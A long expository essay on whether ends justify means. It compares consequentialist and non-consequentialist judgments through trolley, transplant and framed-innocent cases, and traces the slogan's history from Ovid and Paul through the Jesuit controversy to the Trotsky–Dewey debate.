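# Do the Ends Justify the Means? Consequentialist and Non-Consequentialist Judgments of Action

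## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

To ask whether the ends justify the means is to ask whether a good enough result can make it right to do something that would otherwise be wrong, such as killing an innocent person. Consequentialists hold that the rightness of acts depends only on how good outcomes are, so they rule out no kind of act in advance. Non-consequentialists hold that something besides the goodness of outcomes bears directly on whether an act is right, and most think some acts are wrong because of what they do to someone, even when they would lead to a better outcome. Elizabeth Anscombe coined the word "consequentialism" in 1958, but the disagreement goes back at least to Jeremy Bentham and Immanuel Kant in the 1780s.

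Philosophers mostly debate this question using invented cases, where they can fix the facts and change one thing at a time. Three of these cases are basic.

### Three cases with the same arithmetic

The Judge and Rioters case and the Tram Driver case both come from *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), by the British philosopher Philippa Foot.

In Judge and Rioters, a mob threatens to kill five hostages unless a judge finds the culprit for a certain crime. Nobody knows who committed it, so the judge can save the hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed.

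In Tram Driver, a tram is out of control and the driver can only steer it from one narrow track onto another. Five men are working on the track ahead and one man on the other. Anyone on the track that the tram enters will die.

Foot also asked why doctors may not kill someone for "spare parts". The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, developed this question into the case now known as Transplant. A surgeon has five patients who will die today without new organs: two need a lung each, two need a kidney each and one needs a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type comes in for his yearly check-up, and when the surgeon asks for his organs, he refuses. The surgeon could save all five patients by taking his organs anyway, which would kill him.

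In each of these cases, one person dies if the agent acts, and five die if the agent does not. Yet Foot expected her readers to say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man, and to be appalled at the framing of an innocent person. Thomson reported that everybody she asked thought the driver may turn and the surgeon may not operate, but she asked informally, so her report should not carry much weight as a survey. Larry Alexander and Michael Moore call the condemnation of the surgeon universal in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), though a number of utilitarian philosophers accept that he should operate if the facts are as described. Still, most readers judge the cases differently, and that difference needs explaining.

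Some explanations that appeal to side effects fail. A judge who frames a man also does serious harm by corrupting the courts, so Foot changed the story so that a private individual kills the innocent man and passes him off as the criminal. She found the idea just as horrifying. In Transplant, one might worry that patients would stop trusting hospitals. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong rules this out by stipulating that the recipients recover fully, the source of the organs stays secret, nobody catches the surgeon, and the surgeon knows that all this is highly probable. The case is now wildly unrealistic, and some philosophers think this makes it unusable as evidence. Still, most people's verdict does not seem to change. Foot's own explanation, based on the difference between injuring people and failing to help them, is only one of several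 candidates.

### Outcome, end, means and side effect

The *outcome* of an act is everything that will be the case if the agent does it, including the act itself. If the surgeon operates, the outcome includes the recovery of five patients, the death of a young man, and the fact that the surgeon killed him after he had refused. In everyday use, "consequences" covers only what comes after the act. Philosophers now mostly use the wider sense, which Douglas Portmore calls standard in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*.

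A consequentialist can think that breaking a promise is bad in itself, whatever happens next. Rawling notes in *Deontology* that a commitment made last week can contribute to how bad today's outcome is. So it is wrong to picture the dispute, as people often do, as one between those who look at acts and those who look at consequences.

An agent's *end* is what the agent aims at. A *means* is what the agent brings about to reach the end, and a *side effect* is a result the agent foresees but does not need for the plan. The tram driver's end is to save the five men, and his means is turning the tram. The death of the man on the other track is a side effect. The surgeon's end is also to save five people, but his means is removing the young man's organs, which kills him. The judge's means is an execution.

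Foot illustrated the difference by supposing that the man on the narrow track finds a foothold on the side of the tunnel and survives. The driver then has no reason to kill him and is presumably delighted. But if hanging fails to kill the judge's victim, the judge must have him killed some other way, because the plan fails if he lives. Thomson used a related test, in which the one person vanishes just before the agent acts. The surgeon can then no longer save his patients, but someone who turns a trolley away from five people still saves them.

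The surgeon might object that he needs only the organs, so the death is a side effect too. Foot considered a similar excuse from cave explorers who blow up a fat man stuck in the exit and say they only wanted him out of the way. She thought the blowing up and the death were much too close together for the excuse to work, though she admitted that it is hard to say how close is too close.

### Act consequentialism and utilitarianism

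The simplest and best-known consequentialist theory is *act consequentialism*, the view that an act is right if and only if no available alternative has a better outcome. Write O(a) for the outcome of act a, and V for how good an outcome is. Then:

**Act a is right if and only if V(O(a)) ≥ V(O(b)) for every available act b.**

Portmore's wording is slightly different. It says that an act is right if no alternative has an outcome that ranks above its own. The two versions differ only if some outcomes cannot be compared, so that neither is better and they are not equal. Scheffler (1982), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, adds that most such theories use expected value, which weights each possible outcome by its probability. The outcomes in the three cases are certain, so the simple formula is enough. It states what makes an act right and does not require anyone to calculate before acting.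 Sinnott-Armstrong compares it to the laws of physics, which govern a golf ball's flight even though golfers do not work them out before a shot.

If V counts how many of the six people survive, acting scores 5 and holding back scores 1. The judge should therefore frame the man, the driver should turn and the surgeon should operate, because V does not depend on how the one person dies.

An act consequentialist who dislikes these results can only change V. One proposal that Sinnott-Armstrong discusses is that a killing is worse than a death that nobody inflicts. So let each killing cost k points, whoever does it:

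| Case | Score if the agent acts | Score if the agent holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Transplant | 5 − k | 1 |
| Tram Driver | 5 − k | 1 − 5k |
| Judge and Rioters | 5 − k | 1 − 5k |

If k is greater than 4, the surgeon must not operate, because if he doesn't, his patients will die of organ failure and nobody will have killed them. The driver should still turn, since he kills five men if he stays on course. So one adjustment yields the usual verdicts on both cases, which is better than critics of consequentialism sometimes allow. It does not yield the usual verdict on the judge, because the mob will kill the hostages if he refuses, and five killings are worse than one however large k is. To get that verdict, the judge's own killing would have to count for more than the mob's, but V as Scheffler describes it is impersonal, meaning that the ranking of outcomes does not vary from one person to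 another.

The formula doesn't specify what makes an outcome good, but *utilitarianism* does. In Bentham's version, the goodness of an outcome depends only on the pleasures and pains in it, including how intense they are and how long they last. Sinnott-Armstrong divides classic utilitarianism into at least eleven claims, among them that pleasure is the only good, that one should add up the good of different people, and that a benefit to one person matters as much as a similar benefit to any other. Most pairs of these claims are logically independent, so a philosopher can keep some and drop others. G. E. Moore counted beauty and knowledge as good alongside pleasure. Other consequentialists think that an outcome is better if people share its benefits more equally. In Sinnott-Armstrong's example, even someone who thought that the only good thing was the number of goats in Texas would be a consequentialist.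 David Cummiskey writes in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020) that consequentialism as such has no particular theory of the good.

Someone can reject Bentham's theory of the good, for example because they think a sadist's pleasure is worth nothing, and remain a consequentialist. The Transplant case is a harder problem for consequentialists, because five lives outweigh one on almost any theory of the good.

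### What non-consequentialists add

*Non-consequentialism*, which many authors call deontology after the Greek word for duty, usually makes two claims against act consequentialism.

One is that there are *constraints*, which are moral bars on treating someone in a certain way even when doing so would have the better outcome. If there is a constraint against killing innocent people, the surgeon may not operate, although his patients will die. The other is that there are permissions to do less than the best. Someone who spends $100 on new shoes when the old ones are still wearable could probably have done more good by giving the money to a charity. The formula therefore implies that the purchase is wrong. Most people think that giving the money would be admirable but that buying the shoes is still all right.

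McNaughton and Rawling, in *Deontology*, add special obligations, such as the duty to look after one's own children even if one could do slightly more good for other people's. A theory can include some of these elements without the others. Scheffler took seriously a "hybrid" morality with permissions but no constraints, because he found it much easier to explain why people should have some freedom to pursue their own lives than why they must sometimes refuse to bring about the best result.

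The dispute over ends and means is about constraints. The person who buys the shoes is declining to pursue a good end, not doing something to anyone for the sake of one. In Transplant, the surgeon is pursuing an excellent end, and the question is whether he may kill the young man to achieve it.

Nearly all non-consequentialists take consequences into account. Kamm (2013), in *Nonconsequentialism*, defines the view as a denial that the goodness of consequences is the only thing that settles rightness, which leaves room for it to be one factor among others. Foot relied on numbers when she argued that a driver who must injure either one man or five should injure one. She also declined to conclude that injuring one person to help others is always wrong, whatever the balance of good and evil. So the importance of outcomes is no objection to non-consequentialism.

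### Verdicts, reasons and blame

An act is *forbidden* if it is wrong to do it, *required* if it is wrong not to do it, and *merely permissible* if neither is wrong. Foot thought that a doctor whose supply of a drug could save either one patient or five is required to save the five. Anscombe, in reply, thought that either choice was permissible because nobody could complain of being wronged. As Rawling observes, act consequentialism counts an act as merely permissible only if it ties for best, so almost no acts are merely permissible. Most people think that the surgeon in Transplant is forbidden to operate. If five lives outweigh one and nothing else counts, act consequentialism implies that he is required to operate, not merely permitted to, and that he does wrong if he sends the young man home.

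A reason is *agent-neutral* if it is the same for everyone, so if a phone call would make somebody happy, that is a reason for anyone who can make the call. A reason is *agent-relative* if it refers to the person whose reason it is. For example, the fact that the call would cheer up your friend may be a reason only for you. The phone call example comes from Michael Ridge's discussion in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*. Most philosophers understand constraints as giving agent-relative reasons. Act consequentialism gives everyone, including the judge, the common aim that there be as few killings as possible, other things equal, while a constraint gives the judge his own aim of not killing anyone.

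Judging an act is also different from judging the person who does it. Sinnott-Armstrong describes Alice, who buys a bus ticket home for a runaway teenager. The bus crashes in a freak accident and the teenager dies. If an act's actual outcome determines whether it is right, buying the ticket was wrong, but it would be absurd to blame Alice. Some utilitarians accept both claims and call this blameless wrongdoing. Cummiskey finds it too odd to call such acts wrong and says most consequentialists judge acts by what the agent could foresee.

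A person may also be culpable for a permissible act. Alexander and Moore consider someone who diverts a runaway trolley away from five workers and on to one because he hates the one. Non-consequentialists who think that a bad intention can make an act wrong say that he may not do it. Others ask only whether saving the five depended on using the one. Since it did not, they hold that he may divert the trolley but is still culpable.

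## What "the end justifies the means" has meant

People have mostly used "the end justifies the means" to accuse others. Paul had to deny teaching something like it, Protestants attributed it to the Jesuits, and in the 1930s liberals attributed it to the Bolsheviks. The accused usually replied that they had never held it, or held it only in some harmless sense. These replies often had some merit, because the phrase can express at least four claims, only one of which is act consequentialism.

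In *On Multiple Meanings of the Saying "the End Justifies the Means"*, Karwat (2017) notes that "justify" can mean explain, excuse or authorize, and that the verb in the Polish version is closer to "sanctify".

### Ovid, Paul and Machiavelli

People often give the original as the Latin *exitus acta probat*, "the outcome proves the deeds", from Ovid's *Heroides*, a set of verse letters from mythical women to the men who left them. Phyllis, a Thracian princess, took in the shipwrecked Demophoon, who promised to come back to her and did not. She imagines her countrymen sneering that the outcome proves the deeds, and she wishes failure on anyone who judges actions by how they turn out. If his ships came back, she adds, the same people would praise her good sense. Her complaint is about hindsight rather than means, since she did nothing wicked to reach her goal. It resembles the case of Alice,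 whose gift of a bus ticket looks bad only because the bus crashed. George Washington nevertheless used the line as the motto on his bookplate.

Paul's sentence is closer to the modern slogan. In Romans 3:8 he complains that some people slander him by claiming that he teaches "let us do evil, that good may come", and he adds that their condemnation is just. He had been arguing that human wickedness shows God's righteousness, and a hostile listener could conclude that more wickedness would be better.

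Catholic theologians built a general rule on this verse. According to Mausbach's *Catholic Moral Teaching*, Augustine held that nobody may do what is wrong in itself for a good end. Thomas Aquinas agreed, and required both the act and its end to be good. The Jesuit Paul Laymann concluded that a man who steals to give alms acts unjustly and does not even get credit for charity.

Most people now connect the slogan with Niccolò Machiavelli, but chapter 18 of *The Prince* does not contain it. The nearest words are *si guarda al fine*, "one looks to the end", which Machiavelli writes about the actions of all men, and especially of princes, where there is no court to appeal to. De Luise and Farinetti, in a textbook published by Zanichelli (2010), gloss *fine* as "the final result". Machiavelli goes on to tell the prince to win and keep his state, because then *e' mezzi sempre fieno iudicati onorevoli*,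 "the means will always be judged honourable". His reason is that the crowd judges by appearances and results, and the few who see further don't count.

On its face, this is a prediction about reputation. Machiavelli is telling a ruler what people will think of him, not whether they will be right. He also gives advice in the chapter, some of it shocking, but he has other arguments for it. For instance, he says a prince need not keep a promise that has turned against him, because men are wicked and would not keep theirs to him. If all men were good, Machiavelli says, this would be bad advice. He also still uses the ordinary word for evil (*male*) when he says the prince should not depart from the good if he can help it, but should know how to enter into evil when he has to.

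Garrard, in *Niccolò Machiavelli (1469-1527)*, thinks Machiavelli really is a consequentialist, and that by "wrong" he means only what people conventionally call wrong. Garrard's best evidence is a passage in the *Discourses* on Livy about Romulus, who killed his brother when founding Rome. Machiavelli writes that the deed accuses Romulus but its consequences excuse him. His other example is Pistoia, a town close to civil war between two families. Machiavelli urged Florence to step in forcefully, but the Florentines held back for fear of seeming brutal, and the bloodshed that followed was much worse than the intervention would have been. A consequentialist could make the same argument about total harm. But "excuse" is a weaker word than "justify", and it suits someone who thinks that politicians sometimes cannot avoid dirty hands. Machiavelli's prediction in chapter 18 of *The Prince* that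 success will win praise does not commit him to either view.

### Busenbaum and the charge against the Jesuits

Critics of the German Jesuit Hermann Busenbaum attacked him for writing *cum finis est licitus, etiam media sunt licita*, "when the end is lawful, the means are also lawful". The sentence appears in his *Medulla theologiae moralis*, a mid-seventeenth-century handbook of moral theology. Seminaries used the book for some two hundred years, and it went through more than two hundred editions.

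Busenbaum was discussing what a guilty man may do to escape punishment. According to the Catholic Encyclopedia's *Hermann Busembaum*, he answers that a prisoner facing death or life imprisonment may run away, because the right to preserve one's life is so strong that no human power can oblige a man to give it up, unless the public good demands it. The prisoner must not wound or strike the guards, but he may trick them, for example by giving them food or drink that puts them to sleep, and he may snap his chains or break open the prison. Busenbaum gives the famous sentence as his reason for allowing the trickery and the breaking out.

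Busenbaum rules out violence just before he states the maxim, and elsewhere in the same book he writes that nobody may do a thing that is evil in itself, even to escape death. Read alone, the maxim sounds like a licence for anything. P. Grünberg, a Protestant writer who looked up the context in 1895, was astonished to find nothing sinister in it. He argued that a man who is allowed to escape must be allowed to start escaping, and that it would be absurd to permit the flight and forbid breaking the lock.

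Misquotation helped turn a remark about locks into a maxim for assassins and perjurers. In the 1650s Pascal had mocked the Jesuits for excusing sins by redirecting the sinner's intention. Two centuries later the English Jesuit John Gerard, in *Does the End Justify the Means?*, examined another alleged proof text, by the Innsbruck professor Ludwig Wagemann. Wagemann had asked whether choosing a bad means spoils a good intention. He answered that it does if the man already has the bad means in mind, as when Titus steals in order to give alms. But if Caius first decides to give alms and only later, out of greed, decides to steal for it, his *first* intention was good. A hostile compilation of 1874 left out the Titus example and the final sentence. An English critic, Cartwright, then added his own conclusion that Caius earns the merit of charity by his theft. The ninth edition of the *Encyclopaedia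 Britannica* took another supposed maxim of Wagemann's from an index entry and misquoted it.

The quarrel ended up in court. In 1852 a Jesuit named Roh offered a thousand florins to anyone who could find the principle in a Jesuit book, and nobody collected. When Dasbach, a member of the House of Deputies, offered two thousand in 1903, Count Paul von Hoensbroech sued for the money. The appeal court at Cologne ruled against him in March 1905. It found that the passages he cited dealt with particular questions, such as whether one may persuade a man set on a grave sin to commit a lesser one instead. In Mausbach's example, someone persuades a ruffian who is about to shoot an enemy to flog him instead. The Jesuits who allowed this argued that the advice was good in itself because its object was to reduce a sin. They did not argue that a good end made bad advice good. The court thought their argument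 was open to dispute but did not find the principle in it.

Mausbach and Gerard were Catholic apologists, so one should allow for bias. But Grünberg and the judges had no apologetic motive, and Hoensbroech himself conceded that critics had refuted all the evidence produced before his own.

The Jesuits did think that ends justify some means. Gerard says so openly, and his examples are surgeons who cut off legs to save lives, magistrates who lock up burglars to protect the public, and soldiers who kill in a just war. These acts are lawful only if the end is serious and in proportion to the means, so Busenbaum's prisoner may not get his friends to storm the jail and free everyone. For Gerard, no end can justify an act that is wrong in itself, such as perjury, theft or blasphemy. How much an end can justify therefore depends on which acts count as wrong in themselves. Killing as such does not,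 so a theologian who counted few acts this way could allow quite a lot for the sake of good ends and still sincerely reject the maxim.

### Trotsky and Dewey

By the 1930s the accusation had moved to politics. Stalin was executing old Bolsheviks after show trials, and some of his defenders called the purges necessary for socialism. Critics blamed the purges on the belief that the end justifies the means, and said that Leon Trotsky, the exiled former commander of the Red Army, held it too. In 1937 a commission led by the American philosopher John Dewey investigated the Moscow charges against Trotsky and cleared him. The following year Dewey and Trotsky argued about means and ends in the Marxist magazine *New International*.

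In *Their Morals and Ours* (June 1938), Trotsky begins by asking his critics where their own standard comes from. If neither personal nor social ends can justify a means, the standard must come from outside society and history, which Trotsky thinks leaves only heaven. He calls an appeal to conscience or to a "moral sense" a cowardly way of appealing to God. This dismisses other possible sources much too quickly. Kant tried to derive morality from reason alone, and Trotsky's main reply is that several Russian Marxists who started with Kant ended up in the church or in a White general's government.

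Trotsky's next argument is better. He says the critics accept the principle themselves when they like the end. Anyone who wanted the Spanish Republic to defeat Franco had to accept a civil war, which meant killing old people and children. The Barcelona government also lied to its own population to protect a session of parliament from bombing. He defends his 1919 decree, which made hostages of army commanders' relatives, as a necessary measure in a just struggle. He says a slave-owner who uses cunning and violence to chain a slave is not the moral equal of a slave who uses them to break the chains.

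Trotsky still sets limits on the means. In the last part of the essay, he writes that a means "can be justified only by its end", but that the end needs justifying too. For him, an end is justified if it increases humanity's power over nature and abolishes the power of some people over others. The permissible means are those that really lead to such an end. He excludes any that set workers against each other, that try to make the masses happy without their participation, or that replace their confidence in themselves with worship of leaders.

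It is not clear how much this excludes. In *The Questions of Wendelin Thomas* (1937), a letter to a member of Dewey's commission, Trotsky wrote that no means is good or bad in itself, but also that falsehood and betrayal could never serve the liberation of mankind. A year later he wrote that war without lies was as unthinkable as a machine without oil. Perhaps he would have distinguished lies told to the enemy from lies told to one's own side, but his Barcelona example is a lie told to both.

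Dewey (1938) replied in August with the essay *Means and Ends*. He rejects appeals to eternal truths and conscience as firmly as Trotsky does, though most liberals would have based their objection on them, and he holds that only consequences can justify a means.

He then distinguishes two meanings of "end." One is the *end-in-view*, the idea of a result that guides someone's action, such as a man's idea of the house he means to build. The other is the set of consequences that the action actually produces. Dewey thinks the maxim has a bad name because people use the end-in-view to justify the means. They are sincere about the aim, so they stop checking what the means bring about. In the terms used for the judge and the surgeon, they judge the act by the agent's end and forget its outcome.

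Dewey agrees with Trotsky up to this point, and thinks the word "really" should commit Trotsky to examining every possible means without prejudice. Instead, Trotsky writes that revolutionary morality deduces its rules from the laws of social development, above all the class struggle, "the law of all laws". So he has chosen the means before looking at the results. Dewey compares him to a doctor who deduces the only possible treatment from a law of biology and sees no need to examine anything further.

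Dewey adds that even if the law were true and all history were a history of class struggle, it would not follow that class struggle leads to the liberation of mankind. One would have to show that separately. There are also many ways to carry on a class struggle, and the law doesn't determine which to use. Dewey is willing to accept class struggle as a means if the evidence supports it. But he won't exempt it from the test, since this brings back the bad version of the maxim, in which a noble end-in-view excuses whatever is done in the approved way. As early as 1934, according to Public Seminar's *John Dewey's Encounter with Leon Trotsky* (2014), he had called the methods of official Communism fatal to its professed end.

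Trotsky never wrote his planned answer to Dewey, so Novack (1965) tried to supply one in *Liberal Morality*. He argues that the laws of class struggle are generalizations from centuries of evidence, so using them is no more arbitrary than a lathe operator's knowing in advance that a soft bit will not cut hard steel. This fairly answers the complaint about deduction as such, since nobody can start from nothing every time, but it doesn't address Dewey's other point. The operator knows which bits cut because people have tried them. The equivalent evidence in politics would be cases where class struggle had produced liberation, and in 1938 the Soviet Union was the obvious case to examine.

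Neither man asks whether some means would be wrong even if they worked. Samuel Farber, in New Politics' *Revisiting Their Morals and Ours* (2023), finds it striking that Trotsky, who declined to list forbidden acts, could not name even one or two that no circumstances would allow, such as rape by soldiers or deliberate torture. Trotsky returned to the subject of hostages in *Moralists and Sycophants Against Marxism* (1939), where he argued that artillery kills people at random while hostage-takers can at least choose their victims. This shows that an army that shells cities is in no position to condemn hostage-taking, but it doesn't show that either practice is right.

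### Four readings

At least four claims have been going under the one slogan:

- (a) Only an end can give a point to a means.
- (b) If someone sincerely professes a good end, whatever he does for it is justified.
- (c) A good enough end justifies any means, and the cost of the means does not count.
- (d) An act is justified if its whole outcome, including the harm done by the means, is the best available.

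Almost everyone accepts (a). Cutting off a healthy man's leg for no reason is mutilation, whereas an amputation has a point because it saves a life. Di Basilio, in *Trotsky's Their Morals and Ours, Revisited*, defends Trotsky with a similar argument, that the role of ends is to justify means and that accepting this is different from being willing to use any means at all. He is right about that, but (a) doesn't specify when an end is enough to justify a means, and it is compatible with the view that some acts have a good point and are still wrong.

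Dewey blamed the practice described in (b) for the maxim's bad name, and the Jesuits' accusers tried to find (c) in Jesuit books. Act consequentialists reject both and hold (d). Claims (c) and (d) are easy to confuse because they lead to the same answer in the usual examples.

If we count only deaths in the story of the judge and the rioters, (c) and (d) both allow the judge to frame the man, because one death prevents five. Now suppose the mob blames a gang and will release the five hostages only if the judge executes seven innocent people. His end is still to save five lives. If that end was good enough to justify any means before, it still is, so on (c) he may have the seven killed. On (d) he may not, because seven people will die if he does it and five if he refuses.

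Claim (d) also requires the judge to consider his other options. Suppose that, in the case of the single innocent man, he could get the hostages released by paying a ransom, with nobody hurt. Framing the man would still save a net four lives compared with doing nothing, but it would be wrong on (d) because paying the ransom is better. On (c), having a better option makes no difference.

For an act consequentialist, the judge's sincerity isn't enough to justify his act either. Suppose he frames the man to save the five hostages, but the mob kills them anyway, so six people die instead of five. On (b) he was justified, because he aimed to save them. An act consequentialist who goes by actual outcomes must say he acted wrongly. One who goes by expected value will ask how likely it was, on his evidence, that the mob would keep its word, which is close to Dewey's question about the objective grounds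 of a belief.

So the terrible things fanatics have done for the sake of fine ideals are no objection to act consequentialism. If the purges of the 1930s killed a great many people and brought nobody closer to freedom, an act consequentialist condemns them as readily as anyone. It is harder to say whether Trotsky held (d). He sometimes argued as if he did, as when he claimed that harsher measures early in the civil war would have saved hundreds of thousands of lives. But in the same passage he says that the number of victims on each side is not the question, and on (d) that number would almost certainly matter.

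Non-consequentialists disagree with (d) about the original case, where the judge cannot pay a ransom instead, the mob will keep its word, and one death would prevent five. They can agree that saving five people is an excellent end, that it gives the execution a purpose, and that fewer people would die, but they still hold that the judge may not frame the man.

Quoting Paul doesn't settle the dispute, because an act consequentialist can agree that nobody should do evil that good may come but deny that framing the man would be evil in these circumstances. Augustine and Busenbaum would have rejected that reply because they thought some acts are wrong whatever their consequences.

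## The case for judging acts only by their outcomes

A judge refuses to frame an innocent man, although doing so would save five hostages and lead to a better outcome. Act consequentialists think the judge's refusal needs defending. They find it strange that morality would ever forbid bringing about the best available outcome, and much of their case rests on this point.

### Why forbid the best outcome?

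Foot rejected consequentialism, but Scheffler (1985) quotes her as tracing its appeal to a "rather simple thought", namely that choosing a worse state of affairs over a better one is never right. This thought is harder to reject than it looks, because an outcome includes the act itself. The consequentialist can count the injustice to the framed man as a very bad thing, add it to his death, and still find five deaths worse. The critic therefore can't reply that the consequentialist has ignored the injustice. Anyone who then forbids the framing is asking the judge to knowingly choose the worse of two outcomes.

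Shelly Kagan, an American philosopher, turned this into an argument about the burden of proof. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, his argument starts from a presumption most people share, that we ought to make the world better when we can. Nearly everyone agrees, for instance, that the surgeon has a reason to save his five patients. So the only open question is whether to add anything, such as a constraint against killing, and whoever wants to add it should justify it. Critics of constraints think nobody has managed this. They argue that the preciousness of human life can't justify the constraint, because the five patients' lives are precious too.

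An argument about the burden of proof depends on where it starts, though. Someone could just as well start from the presumption that we must not kill people and ask the surgeon to justify an exception. Sinnott-Armstrong also points out that answering every objection to consequentialism would not show that it is true.

In *Utilitarianism for and against* (Smart and Williams, 1973), J. J. C. Smart defends utilitarianism and Bernard Williams attacks it. Smart explains that a utilitarian makes two evaluations, first ranking the outcomes and then commending the act that has the best one. An opponent can reject either evaluation. The non-consequentialist W. D. Ross, for example, could accept the ranking but refuse to commend the act because the agent had promised to do something else.

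Foot's own answer was more radical. She suggested we get used to the idea that there is "simply a blank" where consequentialists see the best state of affairs. She noted that neither Aristotle's ethics nor John Rawls's theory of justice relies on the goodness of total states of affairs. If there is no such thing as the best outcome overall, nobody prefers a worse one by refusing to frame the man. But someone can doubt that total outcomes have a ranking and still be sure that five deaths are worse than one, and that may be all the consequentialist needs in a case with such simple numbers.

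### Equal concern for everyone

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick tried to support utilitarianism with principles he considered self-evident. One is that any individual's good matters no more than any other's "from the point of view of the Universe". Another is that a rational person ought to aim at good in general, not just part of it. If everyone's good counts equally and I ought to aim at all of it, it seems that I should save five people rather than one. Sidgwick (1907) extended this concern to every being capable of pleasure and pain, because it seemed arbitrary to stop at human beings.

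The equality principle supports the argument less than it seems to. A non-consequentialist can agree that the young man in Transplant matters as much as each patient, and add that each of the six has an equal claim not to be cut up for the others. The principle that we should aim at the general good does conflict with constraints, but only if it means that nothing limits how we may pursue that good, which opponents don't find self-evident.

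Smart gave up trying to prove utilitarianism. He thought that ultimate moral principles express attitudes, so he appealed to an attitude he expected his readers to share, the wish that things should go well for everybody, which he called generalized benevolence. Any system of rules will sometimes require an act that leaves people in avoidable misery, and Smart thought that anyone who followed the rules in such a case could be accused of heartlessness.

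Smart gives the example of a dying man on a desert island who asks his companion to give his hoard of gold to the South Australian Jockey Club. The companion promises, but after getting home gives the gold to a hospital that needs an X-ray machine. Nobody else knows about the promise, so breaking it does not damage people's trust in promises. Smart asks who could condemn the companion's act while thinking of the patients with painful tumours whom the gold would save.

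The example is a good argument against the view that a promise must be kept whatever is at stake. It doesn't show much about killing, because the only person who might have been wronged is already dead and has lost only his say over some gold. Smart conceded that a restrained theory, which accepts benevolence and adds principles of justice, is harder to argue against.

The economist John Harsanyi argued instead from rational choice. He held that well-informed people who did not know what place they would occupy in society would choose a kind of consequentialism. To apply this to Transplant, suppose the six people know that five of them need organs and one is healthy, but not who the healthy one is. Each has a five in six chance of living if the surgeon operates and a one in six chance if not. All six would vote for the operation if they cared only about surviving. However, the young man in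 the story knows he is the healthy one and has refused. It is unclear why a vote he would have cast in ignorance should override that refusal.

### Actual and expected outcomes

The case of Alice's bus ticket showed that an act consequentialist can judge an act by what happens or by what was likely to happen. Smart calls an act *right* if it in fact has the best results, and *rational* if it was likely to have them given the evidence available to the agent.

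In one of Smart's examples, a man near Berchtesgaden in 1938 jumps into a river and rescues a stranger, who turns out to be Hitler. Smart thinks the rescue was the wrong act because the world would have been spared a great deal if Hitler had drowned. But the man had a good motive, and he acted rationally, since saving a drowning stranger usually does good. Perhaps we should give him a medal to encourage others.

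Most consequentialists who go by likely results use *expected value*. If an act a could lead to outcomes o₁, o₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then:

**EV(a) = p₁V(o₁) + p₂V(o₂) + …**

The act with the highest expected value is not always the one that will probably turn out best. Suppose a rescue team can take a route that is certain to save ten people, or a route with an 80 per cent chance of saving eleven and a 20 per cent chance of saving nobody. The second route will probably do better, but its expected value is 0.8 × 11 = 8.8 lives, so the team should take the first. Smart overlooked this difference in the first edition of his essay and credited David Braybrooke with pointing it out.

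The verdict also depends on which probabilities go into the sum. Sinnott-Armstrong imagines a father who feeds his children a rotten hamburger because he isn't paying attention, and a son who feeds his sister one because he doesn't know that bad meat makes people ill. If only the harm that the agent foresees counts, neither acts wrongly. The father acts wrongly if we count harm that he could have foreseen, and both do if we count harm that was objectively likely.

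Often nobody can put a number on the probabilities. Smart gives the chance of a new war as an example, and he admits that utilitarianism will lack a secure foundation until someone produces an adequate theory of objective probability. He adds that ordinary prudence has the same problem, as does any rival theory that gives some weight to doing good. He seems right. Someone deciding whether to emigrate also weighs vague chances, and we still think those chances matter to the decision.

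### A criterion is not a method of deciding

Critics often object that nobody could work out all the effects of an act before doing it. Consequentialists reply that people don't have to, because the formula is a *criterion of rightness*, which determines whether an act is right, and not a *decision procedure* for choosing what to do. The best way to meet a criterion may be to stop thinking about it. Sinnott-Armstrong compares this to investing, where the criterion of success is total return but the best procedure may be to buy an index fund and leave it alone.

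An act done for selfish reasons can also have good consequences. In an example from Peter Vallentyne (2006), in *Consequentialism*, a thief steals a yacht to sell it, unaware that it belongs to terrorists who were about to use it to kill thousands of people. The theft may well be permissible by the consequentialist criterion, although the thief never considered anyone's good.

Most consequentialists recommend rules of thumb for ordinary life. Smart (1956) held that rules matter only as rules of thumb and as existing institutions whose effects a utilitarian has to take into account. A man who sees someone drowning should jump in without asking whether the swimmer is a dangerous criminal. Rules also protect people from their own bias. Suppose somebody has informally promised to take one job and then gets a better-paid offer. If he weighs the consequences, he will probably underestimate the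 harm of breaking his word and overestimate the good he could do with the money. Moore argued that nobody should ever reason as an act consequentialist in a particular case, which Smart thought was an exaggeration.

Sidgwick drew a similar distinction between the usefulness of an act and the usefulness of praising or blaming it. A blacksmith who carelessly leaves out a nail might cause the loss of a kingdom, but it would be pointless to blame him more than any other careless blacksmith. Williams objected that this makes moral comment a way of managing people. Praise and blame would be somewhat less effective if people knew that utilitarians used them only for influence, so utilitarians can't be fully open about the practice. This is a real problem for the utilitarian view of blame, but it doesn't refute the claim that acts should be judged only by their outcomes.

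This explains why good consequentialists would seldom calculate the outcomes of their acts and would hardly ever think of killing a patient. But it doesn't help when someone has time to think, has excellent information, and sees that the best outcome requires an atrocity.

### McCloskey's sheriff

H. J. McCloskey described a case like Judge and Rioters, but with more lives at stake. The sheriff of a small town can prevent riots that will kill hundreds only by framing and executing an innocent man. In *A non-utilitarian approach to punishment*, McCloskey (1965) concluded that utilitarianism, applied consistently, requires unjust punishments that ordinary morality can't accept. He thought that judging rules instead of acts by their outcomes was no better.

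The usual first reply is that framing people has hidden costs. Somebody might discover what the sheriff did, and then the town would lose confidence in the law. How much this proves depends on the numbers, which are easiest to see in Transplant. Operating saves five people and kills one, so it gains four lives. Let p be the probability that someone discovers the killing, and L the number of further people who will die if that happens, mostly because frightened patients stay away from hospitals. The expected gain from operating is then:

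**4 − pL lives**

If L is 1,000, the operation has the better expected outcome only if p is below 0.4 per cent. That is hard to achieve, because a surgeon can't carry out five transplants alone. Suppose ten people know, and each independently has a one in 1,000 chance of talking. The probability that at least one talks is about 1 per cent, so operating has an expected net loss of about six lives. For the operation to have the better expected outcome, each person's chance of ever talking would have to be below about one in 2,500.

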